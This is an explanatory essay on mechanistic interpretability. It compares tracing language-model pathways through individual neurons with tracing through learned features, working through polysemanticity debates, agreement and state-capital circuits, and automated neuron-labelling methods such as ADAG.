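Cammarata argues more broadly that neural networks don't need untangling at all. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent aren't yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one main job each. This is a reasonable way to count for a trace, because the sign is known on any given prompt, but it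 doesn't imply that 90 percent of neurons have one meaning.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which responses count as related. Cammarata attributes most remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its responses unrelated. But almost any two things can be connected by enough small steps, so this explanation needs evidence of how the neuron developed. Cammarata reports watching neurons develop this way during training, which is better evidence than a plausible explanation made up afterwards.

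The strongest support comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, and judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, and did not seem to pack unrelated things together. If a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity, neurons in the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things. But these are one researcher's judgements about image classifiers, and the essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis.

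Weak activations make it harder to count the neurons that respond to only one subject. Cammarata's essay describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Whether it counts as a detector for one ship or for a loose group of subjects depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata says the share of neurons with only one subject changes with this threshold, and warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

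Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations because they found that neurons exert most of their downstream influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, where descriptions also predict them best. Ameisen and colleagues, who chose learned features, likewise found that neurons become more interpretable as their activations rise. But discarding weak activations also discards the evidence most likely to count against tracing pathways through neurons. If a model spread a concept over many neurons, each might be only weakly active when the concept appeared.

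Tigges and colleagues propose defining a neuron by its computational role, meaning what activates it and how later neurons use it, rather than by whether the texts that activate it look similar. They report that most neurons have one dominant role and acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. This definition suits pathway tracing, which already looks at what comes before and after a neuron.

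### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, approached polysemanticity by looking at what neurons output. The "John" neuron described earlier would look polysemantic if we counted the subjects that activate it, but its contribution is easy to state.

To read what neurons contribute, they used the J-lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Elie explains the calculation in *J-space, open models*. A researcher nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer's vector changes, and averages the response over many prompts and positions to get a matrix J. Multiplying a neuron's write vector by J, and then by the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, shows which tokens the neuron tends to promote or suppress.

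In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Neurons would do this often if their write vectors, which are fixed, commonly mixed unrelated concepts.

However, the J-lens may not detect every kind of mixture. Gurnee, Sofroniew and their co-authors designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and they argue that a much larger amount of automatic processing underlies these concepts. A neuron might promote "John" and also add a signal that no token describes, such as one that affects where a later head attends. A readout in tokens could show only "John".

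Their finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers answers the objection that representations change from one layer to the next. This helps with tracing because a contribution from layer 5 can remain in the residual stream until layer 25, and one label can then describe it the whole way. The finding also weakens one reason for using CLTs, which learn a separate decoder for each layer that a feature writes to. They also found that many neurons are involved in recalling a fact, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

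The meaning of a neuron or learned feature might also depend on how strongly it is active and on what else is active. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the model's activations. He also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated third when added together. If this were common in ordinary processing, a "Texas" direction might mean different things at strength 2 and strength 8, and no single label would suit a neuron's write vector or a feature's decoder vector. But Hewitt trained his vectors to have these effects, so his results show that the effects are possible, not that a model's own neurons usually produce them.

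*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) rejects both neurons and existing learned features more directly. It requires a basic unit to explain the model's internal activity accurately and to stay clear when the text changes, and finds that neither fully meets both requirements. It proposes another learned unit, called an atom, and reports better accuracy and stability in Gemma and Llama models. Like existing learned features, atoms would still have to be found by training or fitting something to each model.

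### Which text to test on

Most of these results come from ordinary text, but people want to interpret models largely because of what they might do in unusual situations. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes this objection to Goodfire's results and suggests harder tests:

- random puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt
- nonsense text and tokens that are known to cause strange behaviour
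- system prompts and other documents that training has given special emphasis
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

Average loss can miss failures on such text. If the weakest activations mattered only on one token in a thousand, ablating them could raise the loss there by 3 and the average by only 0.003. The same objection applies to SAEs and transcoders, perhaps more strongly, because they are trained to reproduce activations on a particular collection of text. A neuron computes the same function on a jailbreak as on a news article, even if its description no longer fits. A transcoder may fail to reproduce the MLP's output on the jailbreak, although its error nodes would show that something was missing.

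The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Neither neurons nor learned features meet this standard just by having sensible labels. For example, the label "Texas" for a unit that is active on a question about Dallas is unsurprising because it can be guessed from the prompt.

### What would settle the dispute

Neurons are now the more sensible default for tracing through MLPs. They need no extra training and leave no error nodes, and in the one benchmark that compares them carefully with SAE features, their circuits are as small and as faithful. The claim that people can understand neurons is less secure, because the evidence depends partly on thresholds and concepts chosen by researchers who favour neurons.

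To strengthen that case, supporters of neurons would need to fix the criteria for "one concept" in advance and have other people label randomly chosen neurons, including their weaker activations. According to the reply to Goodfire, a labelling study of the 90 percent claim is in preparation. Supporters would also need to show that strong activations remain sufficient on jailbreaks and new puzzles, and that the number of neurons in a trace stays manageable as models grow.

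Supporters of learned features would need to show that features outperform hidden activations, rather than MLP outputs, with the same model, prompts and tracing method. Error nodes would have to count against the features' score. The most convincing result would be a pathway that is simple in terms of features but unintelligible neuron by neuron. The weights of later neurons in that pathway would have to recover a concept from a combination of earlier neurons, as the car circuit was supposed to show. Intervening on that combination would have to change the model's answer as predicted, while intervening on the individual neurons would not reveal the concept.

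## What have complete traces of neuron pathways shown?

Researchers have followed a few behaviours neuron by neuron from the prompt to the answer, including subject-verb agreement. In 2019 Lakretz and colleagues studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and found units that carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural forward to the verb. In October 2026 Yao and colleagues published a pathway for the same behaviour in the transformer pythia-1b.

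### From "keys" to "are"

The route from "keys" to "are" in "The keys to the cabinet", outlined earlier, has three parts, in layers numbered 0 to 15:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, detect plurals. They are highly active on plural nouns, and about as active on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns.
- Head 7 in layer 13 carries the number to the last token.
- Eight neurons at the last token, in layers 14 and 15, adjust the scores of the verbs. Some promote the correct verb, and others seem to work against it.

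Yao and colleagues call the ten upstream neurons amplifiers because the number signal probably arises before them, in the layer 0 MLP. They left that MLP out of the circuit because ablating it at the subject damages the model's behaviour in general. The trace therefore starts slightly late, when the stream already contains some information about number.

Since the amplifiers respond only to plurals, singular seems to be the default. This fits the model's behavior early in training, when it had not yet learned agreement and preferred the singular verb after every subject.

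The circuit's necessity is 78 percent and its sufficiency 83 percent, as calculated earlier. For comparison, the researchers also intervened on everything in the region they had searched, which contains about 115,000 neurons:

| Part of the model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The head and all neurons in the region | 83% | 88% |

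The 18 neurons therefore add almost as much to the head's effect as all 115,000 do. Some of the remaining effect comes from outside the region, because a second head (in layer 15) and some neurons at the preposition "to" also carry grammatical number. Yao and colleagues don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism.

The table is weaker evidence about the ten amplifiers than it seems, because the whole-circuit experiment also overwrites the head's output and so hides any effect the amplifiers have through the head. In a separate analysis, the researchers ran a better test by patching only neurons at the subject. They ranked these neurons by attribution and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that scored at least 50 percent on both measures. In the finished model, this set had at least 18 neurons. Ten well-chosen neurons might do better than the top ten in the ranking, but the ten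 amplifiers probably don't supply everything the head reads.

The circuit also leaves out the difficult part of agreement, which is keeping track of which noun is the subject. Yao and colleagues point out that the model has to do this however far away the verb is. In this sentence, the head has to take its information from "keys" even though "cabinet" is nearer. The test that links neurons to the head follows only the information the head moves from the subject, so it can't identify the neurons that make the head attend to the subject.

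### One number inside the head

The head's content at each token is a vector of 256 numbers. To find out how much of it concerns agreement, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction d so that swapping only the part of the vector along d changes the model's answer. If d has length 1, the swap is

new content = content + ((content on the other prompt − content) · d) × d

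Suppose the head's content had only two numbers, (1, 5) for "key" and (4, 3) for "keys", and d were (1, 0). The difference along d is 3, so the swap adds 3 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged, turning (1, 5) into (4, 5).

Swapping along the trained direction had a sufficiency of 71 percent, slightly more than the 68 percent for swapping the whole head. Swapping the other 255 dimensions had a sufficiency of −3 percent, which means it pushed the model slightly towards the original verb. Three training runs of DAS gave nearly identical scores.

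One would expect to find a single direction for a choice between two verb forms, especially when DAS trains the direction to make that choice. The result for the other 255 dimensions is more informative, because intervening on them should still have changed the answer if the head carried grammatical number in several separate ways.

### Other kinds of sentence

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, like "The keys to the cabinet". They then tested it on other constructions and on 80 Wikipedia sentences, writing the matching singular or plural version of each by hand.

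| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The keys to the cabinet | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The athlete that met the managers | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The keys | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | – | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia result matters most, because the circuit came from templates and could easily have depended on their wording. The lowest scores are for sentences with nothing between subject and verb. In these sentences the subject is the last token, so the model doesn't have to move the subject's grammatical number to another position, and the head may matter less.

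The circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb to the end of the phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet often". The adverb doesn't affect which verb is correct, so the circuit covers less than the grammatical rule. Despite the high scores in the table, a pathway that works across several constructions and on natural text can still fail after a one-word change.

### How the pathway changed during training

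The developers of the Pythia models released copies saved throughout training, so researchers can trace the same behaviour at different stages. Pythia-1b learned subject-verb agreement early. The share of sentence pairs in which it got both verbs right was less than 2 percent after 512 of 143,000 training steps and 99.0 percent after 2,000. By the end of training the share was 94.8 percent, and the remaining errors were in sentences where the noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject, such as "The key to the cabinets".

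The route kept changing after the behaviour had stabilised. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the number information. By step 18,000, head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end. One of the two earlier heads remained as a weaker second route.

Yao and colleagues took the 32 neurons with the highest attribution at each checkpoint and tested which head each one worked through. Early in training, most worked through the main head in layer 15. Later, many upstream neurons worked through both that head and the one in layer 13, and by the end most worked through the layer 13 head.

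This gradual change probably explains why accuracy didn't collapse. Heads in layers 13 and 15 can both read what a layer 5 neuron adds to the stream, so the neuron can supply both while one takes over from the other. The new route also allows more processing afterwards, because neurons in layers 14 and 15 can act on a layer 13 head's output.

The number of neurons needed at the subject tended to fall, though not steadily. The smallest set that scored 50 percent on both measures had about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The researchers tested only set sizes that were powers of two and estimated these counts by interpolation. Many of the same neurons remained important throughout. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end.

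Ten training runs of a smaller model, pythia-410m, showed the same general pattern. In every run, the set of the three most important heads at step 2,000 differed from the set at the end. The number of neurons rose sharply again in two runs, at points where training had become unstable.

Yao and colleagues don't know why the circuit reorganises. They suggest that training first assembles a diffuse circuit from whatever features are useful, and that this serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. Accuracy didn't indicate which mechanism the model used. The pythia-1b model was good at agreement both at step 2,000 and at the end of training, but someone who traced it at step 2,000 would have named the wrong head for the finished model.

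### Choices behind the 18 neurons

Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand. They chose to follow a single head after seeing that it carried most of the signal. They used RelP, the gradient method described earlier, to propose neurons, and then added a few that RelP had not selected.

The extra neurons came from an earlier analysis with DAS. It found that one direction in the residual stream represents number at each layer, but that this direction changes between layers as MLPs add more number information. To find neurons responsible for the change, the researchers multiplied each neuron's write vector by the difference between its activations on singular and plural subjects. They then checked how closely the result aligned with the number direction in the next layer.

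This left 21 candidates. The researchers removed three that barely affected the scores to get the final 18. They acknowledge that a smaller or better circuit may exist. Their choices are easier to accept because they found the candidates on 400 pairs of sentences and measured the main result on 192 others.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could associate Dallas directly with Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind and traced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each with RelP.

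For the Dallas question, the trace contained 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and these fell into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
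| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | One responds to words ending in "un" |

The names of the groups are more clear-cut than the descriptions of the neurons in them. Neither of the "Dallas" neurons responds specifically to Dallas, and both could as easily be classed as neurons for places in Texas. Neurons of that kind would still be a sensible first step towards "Texas", but they blur the boundary between two of the groups.

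To test the groups, Arora and colleagues steered them one at a time, multiplying the neurons' activations by a fixed factor. They selected one factor between −4 and 4 for each group. A factor of 0 silences a neuron, and a factor of −4 makes it subtract four times what it would normally add.

Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that matched the groups' names. With the Texas group suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is good evidence that the model represents "which state" separately from "what kind of answer", as a two-step process would require. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not by itself explain why suppressing Texas neurons produces another state's capital.

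Steering the six neurons in the "state" group did not change the top answer, even though they had enough attribution to enter the trace and had sensible descriptions. Other neurons may carry the same information, or RelP may have overestimated the influence of these six. In either case, attribution and a plausible description weren't enough to predict the effect of steering.

The steering experiments also tested the groups more thoroughly than the connections between them. Steering the Dallas neurons changes the answer, which shows that they matter, but they might affect it without going through the Texas neurons. Testing the connection would take a second run that steers the Dallas neurons while holding the Texas neurons at their original activations. Yao and colleagues did this kind of test for their attention head. For the capitals circuit, the evidence for the arrows between groups is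 mainly RelP's edge weights.

### One neuron that helps turn a state into its capital

In a second experiment, on all 50 questions, Arora and colleagues varied the activation of neuron 8079 of layer 23, which had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. According to its description, this neuron responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question.

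Steering only this neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. For the Dallas question, that would mean answering "Texas" instead of "Austin". "Texas" doesn't appear in the question, so the model must have worked it out from "Dallas". This experiment alone doesn't prove that the model uses Texas to reach Austin, since it could compute both separately. But together with the result for the Texas group, it makes the two-step explanation much more likely than a direct association.

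The neuron is also the best-supported part of the circuit, because the researchers tested it on dozens of questions, whereas the six groups come from a single question.

### The same question in Claude

Arora and colleagues modelled their study on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Anthropic team used features learned by a cross-layer transcoder instead of the model's own neurons, and grouped these features by hand into categories that match the six neuron groups. When they replaced the active Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

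That swap is a stricter test than suppression. Many kinds of damage could make a model name the wrong capital, but only changing which state the model represents should make it name the capital of the state the researchers chose.

Arora and colleagues find it striking that two different models and two different kinds of unit led to the same categories. The agreement suggests that the steps aren't an artefact of the transcoder. But the studies weren't fully independent, because the second team knew the first team's categories when it picked its 23 neurons. The wording of the question also suggests most of the categories, so anyone sorting a few hundred neurons from a question about capitals, states and Dallas would probably look for groups with those names.

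The neuron study produced the same kind of explanation without a transcoder. But the two studies used different models, so it's unclear whether the 23 neurons explain more or less of Llama's answer than the features explain of Claude's.

### Recalling a fact

The capitals question combines facts stored in the model, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas. Researchers have found it harder to explain how a model retrieves a single fact. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a Pythia model retrieves the sport an athlete plays. They located the lookup in the early MLP layers but could not explain how the neurons there performed it.

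Part of the difficulty is that facts like these are arbitrary. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone suggests basketball, so the model has to memorise the combination. A model can get from Dallas to Austin through Texas, but there may be no similarly meaningful step between recognising the two names and producing the sport.

Shone and Dunlap returned to fact recall in November 2026 and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The neurons involved, which generally represent concepts related to the fact, lie on several paths at once. The researchers usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

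A fact is hard to remove when several paths contribute to it. Suppose the correct answer leads the next most likely answer by 5 logits, and three paths each contribute 2 to that lead. Switching off one path reduces the lead to 3, and switching off two reduces it to 1, so the model makes a mistake only when all three are off. An experiment that switched off only one path at a time would never produce an error, even though every path contributes.

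This may be compatible with the capitals study, where one neuron could change most of the answers, because neuron 8079 helps determine what kind of answer the model gives. When the model outputs "Texas" instead of "Austin", it still gives the correct state for Dallas, and there is no evidence that it has lost the information about the capital. A neuron that selects the type of answer could plausibly be a bottleneck even if the facts are spread over many neurons.

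The 2026 result only partly answers the question from 2023. Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain how the model looks up a fact. Shone and Dunlap have shown that distributed facts can be readable, which matters for monitoring the concepts active in a model. If a neuron that adds "basketball" is active at "Michael Jordan", a reader can see what the model has retrieved, but not how earlier neurons combined the two names to activate that neuron.

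Readable paths don't necessarily make facts easy to edit, either. The "John" neuron described earlier contributes to two unrelated facts, so weakening it to damage one would probably damage the other too.

### What people chose by hand

In all three cases, researchers could recognise what many of the neurons in the middle of the pathway contribute. They also knew roughly what to look for, since agreement needs a signal for number, the capitals question needs a state, and recalling a fact should involve related concepts. This knowledge helps researchers find the relevant neurons, but also makes it easier to overlook neurons that don't fit their expectations.

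The capitals circuit depends the most on which neurons the researchers selected. Its diagram includes 23 of the 257 neurons in the trace, or about 9 percent, and Arora and colleagues excluded 12 other neurons from their circuits by hand. The other 234 neurons in the trace passed the same attribution threshold as the ones in the diagram. They might support the two-step explanation or include an unnoticed shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

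Choosing neurons by their descriptions also risks missing relevant ones. The descriptions came from a system that Choi and colleagues published in 2024, which summarises the text on which a neuron is active but leaves out what the neuron writes. Shone and Dunlap found that, as a result, this kind of description doesn't mention "John" for their "John" neuron. The capitals diagram could likewise be missing a neuron that promotes "Austin".

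Selecting units from a single prompt can also mislead, as a study of learned features shows. Hanna and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 small that help complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Given a starting year, these neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model and traced that one sentence. They took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten highest-scoring outputs, then chose the clearest or most interesting by hand.

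Judging by the texts that activated them most, many of the chosen features seemed to detect larger numbers. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the features behaved differently from Hanna and colleagues' neurons. One promoted high numbers whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, close to the 11 in the original sentence. The features may still produce the right comparison when they act together, but individually they didn't do what their labels suggested. Goodfire could see this only because it tested about 100 starting years after tracing the pathway for one.

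Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its own case studies, which it calls "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of its tools. The researchers chose behaviours that their method could explain, then checked the explanations with further experiments. Those experiments can confirm a particular explanation without showing how often the method would succeed on a randomly chosen behaviour.

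## How is a neuron's role worked out from what feeds it and what it feeds?

The trace of the Dallas question contained 257 neurons, and it explains little until someone works out what each neuron does. Researchers used to label a neuron by the texts that activate it most. Newer methods also use the tokens and neurons that activate it, and the neurons and outputs it affects.

### Labels from activating texts

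Bills and colleagues automated the older practice in 2023 by giving language models three roles. The subject, GPT-2 XL, contains the neuron. The explainer, GPT-4, reads the excerpts that activate the neuron most, with its activation marked at each token, and writes a short description such as "days of the week". The simulator, also GPT-4, is given only this description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.

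The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations are 0, 0, 8 and 2 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 4 and 1, the score is 1, the maximum, because correlation ignores scale. Fewer than 1 percent of the model's 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8.

Labelling is now common. Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring model internals, announced in November 2026 that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

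A description can score highly and still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model list words that fitted each description, put the words into sentences, and recorded whether they activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for other strings that activated it. On average, 64 percent of the strings that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50 percent of the strings that activated the neuron fitted its description. The "days of the week" neuron was inactive on "Thursday" in one of the test sentences.

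The scoring method can miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if an excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5 percent. Among the 300 descriptions, those with higher scores were not more accurate.

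In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings, automatic scores for learned features failed to separate trained models from models with random weights. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a label describes something the model learned, unless the same procedure gives lower scores on a random baseline.

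### What the labels leave out

A neuron's role can be unclear even when the texts that activate it are described accurately. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might help count sentences. The activating texts are the same for both roles, but each role would need different downstream neurons.

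Huang and colleagues tested whether the GPT-4 labels help find neurons with a particular effect. One of their number prompts was "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (", which the model should continue with the distance in kilometres, 3.2. They selected neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, patched in those neurons' activations from a prompt with a different number, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They did the same for verbs, times and places.

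On most tasks, neurons selected by their labels had about as much effect as neurons selected at random. Selecting neurons by their number labels worked better than chance, but much worse than selecting neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens. The correlation method also ignores everything downstream, so part of the labels' failure comes from inaccurate descriptions rather than from describing inputs.

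### Attribution profiles

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to use both sides of the neuron. It starts with attribution graphs for a set of related prompts, traced with RelP. For each prompt, it then gives every neuron in the graph an attribution profile made up of two lists:

- **Input attributions** show how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation.
- **Output contributions** show how much the neuron contributed to each of the highest logits.

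Both lists use the attribution formula described earlier. For the inputs, the token's starting vector replaces the activation, and the neuron replaces the output. The second list includes effects through later neurons as well as the direct effect of the write vector.

Tracing a neuron's activity back to the input tokens matters because the cause is often much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the 20 web texts that activated each one most strongly. They then measured how much of the input attribution fell on the eight preceding tokens. Those eight tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, so a person who labels a neuron in a later layer from short snippets may not see the words that activated it.

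A neuron can also affect predictions at later positions in the text. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position.

### Same inputs, opposite outputs

ADAG next looks for neurons that do the same job. It compares two neurons' input attributions by their cosine, does the same for their output contributions, and replaces any negative result with 0. The similarity of the two neurons is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

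similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

Imagine three neurons from the Dallas question, with two input tokens and two logits:

| Neuron | From "state" | From "Dallas" | To "Austin" | To "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A and B have the same inputs, so their input similarity is 1. Their outputs are exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1, which ADAG replaces with 0. The harmonic mean is therefore 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0) = 0. ADAG treats A and B as unrelated, although a label based on the texts that activate them would be the same for both. For A and C, the output similarity is 0.6 and the harmonic mean is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75.

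B lowers "Austin" and C raises it, so their outputs have a cosine of −0.6. An ordinary average of 1 and −0.6 is 0.2, which would still link the two neurons, but the harmonic mean is again 0. Keeping such neurons in separate groups is useful for later experiments, because the effects of silencing B and C together would partly cancel.

The final similarity of two neurons is the average over the prompts where both appear in the graph. A drawback is that two neurons that appear together once, with matching profiles, get the same score as two that match on all 50 prompts.

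### From similarities to groups

To form groups, ADAG uses spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into densely connected parts. The neurons are the points of the network and their similarities are the strengths of the links. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to the others, the method computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) × S × D^(−1/2)

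where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, and strongly linked neurons get similar ones. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then sorts the neurons into k groups by distance. The researcher has to choose k, and Arora and colleagues chose 64 for the capitals questions.

The harmonic mean worked as intended. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite outputs, compared with 10.3 percent of pairs when using k-means directly on the profiles. The groups were also fairly even in size, but they were not sharply separated. They scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means compact and distinct groups. Many neurons could probably have gone into a neighbouring group, so the boundaries in the finished diagram look firmer than they are.

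### Writing and scoring the descriptions

ADAG writes two descriptions of each group, one for its inputs and one for its outputs, using the averages of its neurons' profiles.

To describe the inputs, an explainer model reads the prompts with the most important tokens marked. To describe the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads each prompt with a list of possible next tokens and a number from −10 to 10 for how strongly the group promotes or suppresses each one. A simulator then predicts the numbers from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. ADAG generates several candidate descriptions, keeps the best input description and the best output description, and has a larger model condense the two into a short label.

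Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of a human expert who saw the same information. They used the hand-made groups from the Dallas question, which here included "location" and "say a location" as well as the six described earlier. These are the average scores, with three of the eight groups:

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, machine | Outputs, human | Outputs, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
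| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The machine matched the expert on inputs and did much better on outputs. But the comparison favours the machine, because its score is for the best of 20 attempts, and the same simulator chose that attempt and gave the final score. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 also both wrote the descriptions and acted as the simulator, and a model may follow its own phrasing more easily. Machine descriptions still seem good enough to replace manual labelling in a task like this one, which is useful because nobody can label thousands of graphs by hand.

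### The capitals questions without human labels

Arora and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions and silenced each group in turn. With nothing changed, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent on the Dallas question. Most groups made little difference, but a few had effects that fit their labels:

| Group silenced | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
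| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Not southern capitals | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

The first two rows reproduce the main results of the hand-made circuit. The model names the state when the neurons that begin the name of a capital are silenced, and it no longer clearly identifies the state when the Dallas and Texas neurons are silenced. The third group normally suppresses southern capitals, and silencing it makes "Austin" slightly more likely.

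Another result supports the label on the "state name bias" group. On a question whose correct answer is "Atlanta", silencing this group made "Atlanta" the model's top answer, while the top answer after almost every other ablation was "Georgia".

Some descriptions are much worse than these labels suggest. One group is labeled "Iowa Cedar Rapids", but its input description connects "Rapids" with New York City. Labels also vary between the paper's lists. Group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another. The experiments support the groups with large effects, but the labels of the others are best treated as guesses.

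### One neuron in many circuits

ADAG describes what neurons do on one set of prompts. A neuron that helps with state capitals may do something else in a recipe, so Tigges and colleagues study one neuron at a time across many texts. Each time the neuron fires, they trace which upstream neurons drove it and which downstream neurons it affected, and they call the result a subcircuit. They then cluster subcircuits with similar upstream and downstream neurons into modes and count the modes.

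In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the great majority of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Someone who read only its strongest activations might miss the tornado mode, but giving every subject equal weight might make it look like a neuron for two unrelated things.

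A neuron's write vector is fixed, so the Colorado neuron writes along the same direction whether it fires for Colorado or for a tornado, and only the sign and size can differ. If the model treats the two cases differently, it has to use other activity in the stream to tell them apart. The natural way to study a polysemantic neuron is therefore to look at its upstream and downstream partners.

The number of modes found for a neuron still depends on the grouping method. The "John" neuron described earlier has two unrelated inputs but promotes the same name for both, so a method that emphasises upstream partners would probably find two modes, while one that emphasises downstream partners might find one. A low count also needs to be compared with a baseline, because the same procedure might find few modes for any direction in the model. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline,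 which is the kind of control needed in light of Heap and colleagues' result.

### What 95 percent and 73 percent measure

Tigges and colleagues used research agents to describe neurons in words. These agents are language models that run their own experiments on a neuron before describing it. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the first test, detection, a judge model reads the description and a passage, then predicts whether the neuron will fire. Its accuracy was 95 percent against random text, which is an easy comparison because random text rarely contains near misses. For example, the description "American states" would still do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado.

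Accuracy can also be misleading for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires, but also 4,995 on which it doesn't. Only about 2 percent of its picks would be right, even though its accuracy is 95 percent.

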